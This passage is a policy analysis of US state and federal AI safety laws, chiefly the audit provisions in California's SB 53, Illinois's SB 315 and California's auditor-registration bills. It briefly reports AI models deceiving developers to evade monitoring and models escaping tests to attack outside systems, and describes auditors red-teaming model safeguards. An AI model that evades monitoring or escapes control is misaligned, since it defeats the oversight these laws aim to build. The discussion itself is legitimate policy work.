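The four-year delay was the committee's answer to the shortage of auditors. Firms have little reason to train people for work that nobody has to buy, but if the law sets a date, they know when demand will start. The Assembly committee argued that government should help create a market for auditing when economic forces do not. The clause was a sensible compromise because it let California start with disclosure while committing the state to verification.

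Legislators removed it in late August 2025, according to Transformer, and in the same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records that senators accepted the amended text the next day by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

It is not clear who asked for the cut. Transformer describes quiet lobbying against the bill, mostly in Wiener's office, over paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but it names nobody who objected specifically to the audits. The trade groups Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce sent legislators long objections before the committee added the audit clause. On 11 August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code or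 a safety agreement with a federal agency. His request covered the state's requirements as a whole, and the EU's Code also requires outside testing. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the cut, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### New York's RAISE Act

While California was debating its audit clause, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. The Assembly committee called audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, because New York's would have required large developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance. The New York bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's gave them 15 days. However, the committee's footnote links to an earlier amended version of the New York bill, so the version that legislators sent to Hochul may no longer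 have included the audit clause.

The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 in requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It does not require an outside audit. The two states therefore have nearly the same rules on outside assessment, and a developer can comply with both laws without letting an independent evaluator test its model.

### Who would notice a broken promise

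Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be inadequate as a national standard. It mainly objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, so the group fears that the state will act only in "fairly egregious cases".

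Suppose a company promises in its framework that ten specialists will spend a month trying to make each new model plan cyberattacks, but it falls behind schedule and assigns two people for one week. Its transparency report accurately summarises the internal test and the results, and readers would have no reason to suspect anything. An employee could report the shortfall, and the law forbids retaliation, but many people would hesitate to risk their careers over a test that was merely too short. An auditor with the staffing records would have a fair chance of noticing. By contrast, if the company released the model without a transparency report, anyone could see the breach.

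The group also points out that companies can set their own standards as low as they like. A developer could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The text of SB 53 largely supports this reading, since a developer must justify a material change but does not need the state's approval. SB 53 also does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market, the group says, although a promise in the developer's own framework could create that duty.

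Restoring the audits would solve only part of this, because a company with an empty framework would pass. The state would also need minimum standards for the frameworks, which the group wants too.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. They see its purpose as generating evidence for later policy. Because AI changes so quickly, they think it makes sense to let companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the claims. They say SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

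This defence explains why a state might start with disclosure, but anyone who makes it concedes much of the objection. SB 53 also currently provides only weak verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but it has no right under the law to test a model or to search a developer's records for what a report left out. An official who reads the summary of the shortened cyber test would know no more than the public.

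Much will depend on how specific California expects the frameworks to be, one of the choices Singer and colleagues list for putting the law into practice. If companies have to state who tests what and for how long, whistleblowers and prosecutors can compare those statements with what the companies do. The writers know the subject well but are not detached from it. Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law, and contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

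### The first year

Companies' frameworks and transparency reports are public, but the filings that could reveal the most about accidents and internal use are not. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from public records requests. The state's first summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. The Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* described the new duties, and was listing contact details on its website instead.

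More seriously, the law may not count the incidents legislators could learn the most from. The July 2025 draft covered any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or financial damage, but the enacted text covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to stolen model weights, so a foreign spy agency could steal a developer's most dangerous model and the developer would have no duty under that clause to tell the state.

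The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably falls outside the loss-of-control clause too. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, might cover some escapes. Newsom evidently saw a gap, since his executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider redefining critical incidents to include that attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Leaving out near misses is a serious flaw in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence.

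The order also asked whether independent organisations should verify the documents that developers file under state law. Earlier that month Newsom had signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The experts' recommendations, which are not law, followed on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

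OpenAI also wants a stronger law, but its request is narrower. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asks for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation and for better cybersecurity. It does not ask for independent testing in the passages Engadget quotes.

Supporters of disclosure first could say that their sequence is working faster than they planned. California is considering compulsory outside testing less than a year after SB 53 took effect, while the abandoned clause would not have required audits until 2030. But in his announcements, Newsom has justified the change by citing models that escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, not anything officials learned from the filings. The reporting system was supposed to provide the evidence for such a change, but as far as the public can tell, that evidence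 came from accidents.

Wiener said in February that audit provisions could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether the recommendations become law.

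## The case for auditing the company: Illinois, licensed verifiers and the federal bills

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires the kind of audit that California's legislators cut from SB 53. From 2028, the largest AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the state's disclosure rules and their own safety frameworks.

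The case for auditing AI developers is similar to the case for auditing company accounts. Managers write the accounts and also profit when the figures look good, so lenders and investors expect an outside accountant to check them. An AI developer's staff write its safety framework, apply it and report on the results, often as a launch date approaches. If they cut corners, nobody else may ever find out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents the audit as the next step after transparency, because the state no longer relies only on what developers write about themselves.

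An auditor with access to the company's records can also establish facts that testing a model would not reveal, such as whether the responsible executive saw alarming test scores before approving a launch. The records cover models that the company uses only internally, which outside testers may never see.

Auditing a company depends less than testing a model does on the young science of measuring dangerous abilities. Even if experts disagree about how to show that a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, an auditor can establish that a company promised four tests and ran three. The auditor can do much of the work by reading records at the developer's office, without handling the model weights or a helpful-only version of the model. A careless or dishonest auditor could therefore do less damage than a careless or dishonest tester.

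Audits might change a company's behaviour before they begin. A manager who expects an outsider to read the test logs has a reason not to shorten the tests, and safety staff who want more time can cite the coming audit. No Illinois audit has taken place yet, so this is a prediction.

Requiring audits of AI developers has attracted unusually wide support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the law, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). Their support could mean that the audit is workable, or that they do not expect it to burden them much. Pritzker signed the bill despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and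 colleagues, 2026).

### Who needs an audit, and when

The duty applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois, like California, defines by training compute and revenue. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The revenue count includes affiliates, so a technology group cannot escape the audit by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue.

A large developer must hire an auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The duty to have a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that month would have little history under the Illinois rules to examine. The first informative reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

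Auditors check compliance with Section 10 of the Act, whose rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use closely follow California's. The section also bars developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks.

The Act limits the audit to the developer's obligations under "this Section", although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor would probably look at how a company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe that, but nobody has to audit whether the company told the state about an incident on time. This omission is strange, since an auditor with access to internal records could find a late or missing report.

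### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on site. Developers and auditors will probably argue over what is "reasonably necessary", but the phrase gives an auditor a legal basis for asking for test logs, staffing records and minutes, which nobody outside a company can routinely demand under SB 53.

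The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them, give the company's rationale and include any improvements the auditor recommends. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Checking their authority could be valuable, because a safety officer whom colleagues can overrule or ignore is a warning sign even in a year without violations.

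The rest of the report helps readers judge the audit. It must list the people who took part and any conflicts of interest, and explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The Act also exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

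The audit rules don't require the auditor to warn the state directly. An auditor who discovers that a company has disabled an important safeguard reports this to the company, and the public may not learn of it until the auditor has finished the report and the 30 days have passed.

A developer that fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the companies at the frontier the share is far smaller. The published report may cost a developer more than the penalty, since customers, insurers and rivals can read it.

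In the previous section's example, a company assigned two specialists to its cyber tests instead of the promised ten. Its auditor would ask for the staffing records and see the gap. The audit report would describe the deviation, give the company's explanation and perhaps recommend requiring the safety team's approval for any cut in testing. The company would publish the report, and the Attorney General could sue the company for breaking its framework.

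The weak point in this sequence is that it is slow. The audit happens once a year and the company can release a model without it, so the company could have launched this one ten months before anyone noticed the missing specialists.

### No duty to test the model

The Illinois auditor does not have to test any model. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, could therefore mislead readers by calling the law the first state requirement for third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". Wilson Sonsini (2026) is closer to the law's text when it says that auditors assess the developers' compliance.

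It is less clear whether an auditor could insist on testing a model. The right of access covers "materials", which suggests documents. An auditor could argue that the only way to confirm that a company applied a safeguard is to try it. The company could reply that it promised a filter in its framework, that the filter exists and that it has logs of the filter running. Whoever is right, the company can delay testing by objecting, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may not insist.

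Independent evaluation of models therefore remains voluntary in Illinois, as it is in California. For these evaluations, a developer only has to describe its use of outside evaluators, as under SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the annual compliance audit as the obligation with no counterpart in California or New York.

The audit does make those descriptions more trustworthy. If a developer claims that outsiders tested a model for cyber risks, the auditor can ask to see the contract and the results. A company that described two days of prompting as extensive external evaluation would risk a finding that it had misled the public.

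### A profession that Illinois assumes

Malackowski and Malackowski point out that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" under the Act. Accountants have detailed standards for auditing financial statements, but nobody has an equivalent for checking whether an AI company ran its biological tests properly, and the Act does not assign any state body to write one.

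The rules on who may act as an auditor are also brief. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. This allows a large accounting firm to lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical parts. Neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is hard to tell whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, with which it has business ties.

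Haste may be part of the explanation. The bill had made no progress for more than a year when its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four Senate floor amendments on 11 May 2026. Both houses had passed it by 29 May, 18 days later, which left little time to work out how a new profession should operate.

Supporters can answer, as the California Assembly committee did, that a legal deadline helps create the profession. But Illinois has given auditors only 18 months from the governor's signature, while California's abandoned clause would have given them about four years. Only a few developers need audits, which eases the shortage of auditors, but the first reports will probably vary a lot in quality. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try an audit before the law requires one. This would also give auditors practice.

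### California vets the auditors

California, by contrast, regulates auditors but does not require any AI company to hire one. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, one by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to register auditors and one by Senator Jerry McNerney to recognise the more expert ones.

Under Bauer-Kahan's bill, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit can concern any AI system, however small. It checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a research group that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not have to register.

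Registering is easy. The auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, the standards it applies and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The agency publishes this information along with a statement that the state does not endorse the auditor, so customers will have to judge the auditor's quality for themselves.

The independence rules are stricter than the ones in Illinois:

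- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or employment relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee does not count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control system that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who had an important role in the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months.
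- People working on the audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are doing so.

An earlier, stronger version of the last rule would have barred auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can begin job talks with the company days after signing a favourable report. The hope of a well-paid job can influence an auditor long before anyone mentions one, so legislators should have kept the waiting period.

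California's AB 1405 requires the report to state the limits of the audit, including important gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor received. Illinois requires only a description of what the auditor reviewed, so readers have to guess what was missing. However, California's auditor gives the report to the audited company, and neither has to publish it or send it to the state, so a company that dislikes the findings can withhold them.

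Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting the standards of independence and reporting, and the accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This will bring in experienced auditors quickly, but it could also help large accounting firms dominate the market before AI safety specialists have established themselves.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

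### Recognised verifiers

McNerney's bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher, optional status for auditors. The state may designate an auditor as an independent verification organization, or IVO, if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the methods to assess them. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use.

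An IVO's expertise is therefore closer to model testing than to bookkeeping, and the law explicitly lets an organisation become one without performing compliance audits. A group such as METR or Apollo might fit the description better than an accounting firm. However, SB 813 does not require an IVO to test models.

An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have allowed a covered audit to be either a check of legal compliance or an assessment of the AI system against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A new state commission would have overseen the scheme. The final law keeps only the compliance check and gives oversight to an existing agency.

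The agency must consider whether an IVO is independent of the company it assesses in its control, operations and management. An IVO may charge the company a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must account for conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. Including cybersecurity is sensible because IVOs may handle a developer's most sensitive material.

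Engineers from competing AI companies will join safety experts in the working groups that advise on standards and criteria. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but they will be advising it on how to choose inspectors who may later inspect their employers. How much this conflict of interest matters will depend largely on whether the agency treats their advice as one opinion among several.

The agency must also avoid duplicate work where it can, for example by accepting audits companies have already had for similar purposes. Mondaq (2026) mentions ISO 42001, a general standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, a common type of audit for companies that handle customers' data. Reusing these audits saves money, but evidence that a company is well managed is only weak evidence that its model cannot help somebody make a nerve agent, and the agency would have to avoid treating the two as equivalent.

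*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible". Virginia's SB 384 provides for a study instead.

Illinois will require developers to buy audits but does not vet the auditors. California will keep a register of auditors it has vetted, though nobody has to hire them. Neither state's law refers to the other's, but Illinois officials could still encourage developers to choose an auditor from California's register. Since the largest developers have to follow nearly identical disclosure rules in both states, one audit could check much of what both require.

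### What an audit is worth in court

A company might pay for a voluntary audit because it expects a lawsuit. The first version of SB 813 would have rewarded certification by private bodies that the Attorney General chose. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it created an "immunity shield" against claims for personal injury and property damage caused by certified AI models.

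With immunity in place, if a certifier had missed a serious fault, the injured person would have borne the loss. Certifiers would also have been selling valuable legal protection to the companies they judged, and those companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

The enacted version is much more modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer could present its audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The hospital could reply that the audit never covered cyberattacks, or that the auditor had found the fault and the developer had not repaired it.

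According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, but courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a developer, because any faults it lists are proof that the company knew about them. A cautious lawyer might advise a company with poor controls not to commission one. However, a developer is not liable merely because it failed to meet a standard recognised under SB 813.

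This was a good compromise. An audit has some value in court, so careful companies have a reason to pay for one, but its value depends on how thorough it was and what the company did afterwards.

Illinois offers audited developers nothing comparable. Its Act preserves all existing rights and remedies. Private citizens cannot sue for a breach of the Act itself, but they could presumably read the published audit report before suing on other grounds.

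Investors, lenders and insurers may also push companies towards audits. Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has had an audit, which standard the auditor used and what happened to the problems the auditor found. If lenders and insurers start asking too, a voluntary scheme could feel compulsory. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". A voluntary market is still weak in one respect, because the companies with the worst practices have the least reason to take part.

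### Evaluators stationed at the companies

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brings forward some of their deadlines. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires. It gives the deadline for the register of auditors as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. Either date would be more than a year ahead of the legal deadline and just early enough to be useful for the first audits in Illinois. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

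The order also required the agency to consult national experts and advise the governor by 16 November on whether stationing IVOs inside frontier AI companies was feasible and would work. The agency also had to consider whether the state should check that developers can shut their models down. The recommendations that followed are not law.

Evaluators stationed at the company would address the delay that weakens an annual audit. An auditor who arrives in December has to reconstruct a February decision from emails and memories. A stationed evaluator could attend the February meeting, see the test results the day they came in and ask why the company had cut the last week of testing. If the evaluator could alert the state immediately, officials might learn of a problem before the model's release.

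Proximity can also weaken an evaluator's independence. People who eat lunch with the safety team every day may come to see its problems as the team does, and may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues they like. An evaluator would also rely on the company for a pass, a computer account and invitations to the right meetings. This reliance is in tension with SB 813, which treats operational independence as a criterion for IVOs. The state could reduce the problem by rotating the evaluators, paying them from a common fund and making any refusal of access reportable.

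### Passing an audit against one's own rules

Illinois auditors compare a company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote. One hypothetical developer promises to hold back any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, and to have ten specialists test for this ability. It uses nine because one falls ill. Another developer promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" if its leadership concludes that a model poses a severe risk. It does no testing, and its leadership draws no conclusion.

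An auditor might record a deviation at the first company, if it judged the missing specialist to be material, and would have little to record at the second. Readers who looked only at the results would think the second company was safer. The first company might then replace "ten specialists" with "a suitable team" in its framework and get a clean report the following year. Such audits could therefore make frameworks vaguer.

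The Act provides some protection. A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines its danger thresholds, so an empty framework would fail. The auditor must also assess internal controls, and a company with no testing team would do badly on that assessment. Because the framework is public, outside experts can criticise it. The audit helps them, since there is little point in debating a framework the company does not follow.

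But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, and that approach could be very undemanding. California's abandoned clause would at least have made auditors list the passages too unclear to check. Illinois did not copy this requirement, though it would have cost almost nothing and immediately exposed the second developer.

Homewood and colleagues (2025) divide the design of a compliance review into six choices: who carries it out, what information the reviewers use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect the company's decisions and when the reviews take place. They outline a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each.

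Illinois does well on information and disclosure. Auditors have a right to internal materials, and the public sees at least part of their conclusions. Illinois does worse on the other choices. The developer selects and pays its own auditor. The auditor's overall verdict is whether the company "substantially complied", so unless the auditor explains the deviations well, readers may not be able to tell whether the company published a web page late or skipped a weapons-related test. The company does not have to carry out the auditor's recommendations, and no finding delays a release.

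Better answers to these questions would make the audit more reliable but would not fix weak rules, since even a perfect compliance audit would find that the second developer had kept its empty promise.

A sounder regime would add some testing of the model. Financial audits offer a precedent, because accountants read a company's ledger but also visit the warehouse to count some of the stock and write to the bank to confirm the balance. These checks matter because a neatly kept ledger can still be wrong, for example by listing 1,000 machines when the warehouse contains 600.

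The equivalent of counting stock at an AI company is repeating some of the developer's capability tests. The auditor would choose a sample of the reported results, obtain the same version of the model and rerun the tests with its own staff and enough computing power. If the auditor's scores were much higher than the developer's, the developer would probably have placed the model in too low a risk tier. An honest company could make this mistake by stopping its tests too early, without breaking any promise.

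The auditor would also attack the safeguards. It would try to trick the model into giving forbidden help, look for requests that get past the filters and perhaps try to reach the computers that store the model weights. A compliance auditor can confirm that the company installed a filter, but attacking the filter tests whether it works.

Neither exercise depends on how the company worded its framework. The second developer could no longer rely on its vague promise to consider appropriate safeguards if an auditor showed that its model could take over a hospital's network and that its filters failed within an hour.

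With these additions, the auditor would need hackers and biologists as well as accountants, and might need a helpful-only version of the model. That would make the audit more expensive and a leak more dangerous, so a company audit would lose two of its advantages. Sampling can limit the cost, since an auditor who repeats three tests out of thirty can still catch a developer whose results are generally too low. It does less to reduce the danger from a leak, because even one test may require the helpful-only version.

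An auditor also cannot determine how much danger is acceptable by repeating the tests. Even if the auditor and the developer agree that a model would help an amateur with half the steps of making a pathogen, somebody still has to decide whether the company may release it.

### What a federal law could change

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed the FRONTIER Act. Neither that bill nor a related draft, the Great American AI Act, is law.

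The FRONTIER Act's test is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. A company can keep every promise in its framework and still create an unacceptable risk, or miss a deadline without creating one. Testing for acceptable risk therefore calls for what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, as well as a compliance review.

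Its force depends on who decides what level of risk is acceptable. If each developer chooses its own level, developers are still writing their own rules. If a government body sets the level, it needs a way to measure the risk and a reason for choosing that level, and there is no agreed method for estimating the chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Without such a standard, an auditor asked to judge whether the risk is acceptable would in effect be making public policy while being paid by the company it audits.

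That difficulty may explain why compliance audits appeal to both companies and legislators, who can agree that a developer should do what it says. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law commits it to that principle, but not to letting outsiders judge whether its models are safe enough. Its requests for a stronger California law concerned monitoring and cybersecurity.

Both governors whose states passed audit laws in 2026 blame the federal government for leaving the work to them. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes Pritzker as saying the federal government is "unwilling to step in" and Newsom as calling for robust national rules.

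The Illinois Act lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal measure must require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict as the state's and that cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of incidents. This is more than Illinois clearly requires of its own auditors, who do not have to check the incident reports.

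Under the equivalence clause, a federal measure with no audit requirement could not replace the Illinois Act, and developers would have to comply with both. But Congress can override state law, including that clause. If it did so without requiring audits before 2028, the Illinois requirement could disappear before any company had been audited.

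## The case against compulsory access for private outsiders

Illinois will make AI developers open their records to private auditors, and the EU's Code calls on developers to have private evaluators test their models. The best argument against such duties is that if a model could help somebody cause a disaster, the law should not force its developer to share it with people the developer would not have chosen.

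Theft is the most obvious problem. Suppose each organisation with deep access to a model has a 1% chance per year of letting it leak. Sharing the model with nine assessors would then raise the yearly risk of a leak from 1% to almost 10%. These figures are only an illustration, but a small research group will probably guard its computers less well than a company that spends heavily on security. A developer can also dismiss a careless contractor at once, but it may have to convince a regulator before it can remove an assessor with a legal right of access.

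An assessor's findings can be dangerous too. A report that shows which step in making a pathogen a model helps with most would be useful to a terrorist as well as a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help attackers get around those safeguards.

According to the Forum, the shortage of qualified assessors is worst among people who can both bring out a model's hidden abilities and understand a field such as biosecurity. A new law would not quickly produce more of them, so good teams would have to rush through more models or weaker teams would take the work.

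Even a good team may measure the wrong thing. In the Forum's examples, a test about pathogens might measure only general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise might reward puzzle-solving instead of the skills needed for real attacks. Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's score. Without technical standards, different assessors' results are also hard to compare. Requiring such tests by law could give them more authority than they deserve.

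The risk of theft becomes a stronger argument against outside access as models become more capable, which is also when supporters of outside testing want the deepest access. By contrast, the shortage of assessors should ease if somebody pays to train more. Weak science is the least convincing reason to keep outsiders out, because the developers' own tests rely on the same science and are no better able to show that a model is safe.

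Opponents of compulsory private access still have to say who should check the developers. The Forum describes a system in which developers decide, the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the federal government to test the models.

### Leaving the choice to developers

The Forum's 2025 report describes how Forum members use outside assessors or have considered using them. Throughout the report, the developer decides when to call assessors in and how deeply they look. The report contains no argument against legislation and does not cover regulatory compliance reviews.

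The Forum gives three reasons to hire an assessor:

- *Confirmation* means checking the developer's work. The assessor might rerun tests, review their design or trace the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release the model.
- *Robustness* means examining the model with different methods from the developer's, including attempts to break its safeguards.
- *Supplementation* means adding skills or staff that the developer's own testing team lacks.

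A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a developer often knows which of its results are doubtful. If a model scores just below the company's danger threshold for doing AI research by itself, repeating the tests of that ability may be more useful than repeating every test. A list of tests fixed by law could make scarce experts spend their time on the wrong ones.

The Forum also accepts that scrutiny should increase with risk. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near or beyond one might also benefit from independent methods. However, the developer judges how close its model is to a threshold. The Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights.

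The Forum's idea of third-party assessment is broad. A biologist who writes questions for a company's in-house test supplements the company's work but does not independently evaluate the model. The Forum even allows a company's own staff to do open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that did the original testing. A company could therefore follow much of this advice without any outsider judging its model.

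The main objection is that developers would choose their own examiners. A developer that fears a bad result could avoid commissioning the test, or hire the friendlier of two groups. The Forum lists independent judgement as a mark of a good assessment, but an assessor will struggle to stay independent when its client controls the fee, the access and the timetable.

The industry is also less united behind this position than it was. Trade groups have fought state AI bills, but their letters against SB 53 predate its audit clause, so they are weak evidence of the groups' views on audits. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously. According to Mondaq, OpenAI called the law "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory third-party testing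 in June 2026. Both companies belong to the Forum, so its 2025 report no longer reliably shows what all its members want from legislators.

### The executive order of June 2026

The government can examine a model under a voluntary federal arrangement that gives no one a legal right to demand the examination. President Trump created one on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

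Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can together choose which partners receive the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

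This design deals with several of the objections to private assessors. Officials keep the test questions secret, and the order calls for protections against leaks, dishonest insiders and the theft of intellectual property. It also uses measured ability instead of training compute as its trigger, though only for cyber risks. But the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

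Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the extent of the processes it creates, including NSA tests and a government-managed review period. A developer may also find it hard to refuse to take part. In the same month, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

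Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Their question weakens the claim that voluntary arrangements spare companies from heavy-handed government. Under a statute, developers would at least know in advance what officials may demand and how to appeal.

The other weakness is that either side can withdraw. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. The next president could revoke the order, and a developer that thinks a rival is about to overtake it could skip the review.

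Outsiders also cannot see the terms of the voluntary framework. The administration finished it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to models, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government has a good reason to hide its test questions, but a much weaker one to hide who does the testing, what access they get and what happens when a model does badly.

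### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Unlike the June order, it involves private outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies promised internal controls on dangerous abilities, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

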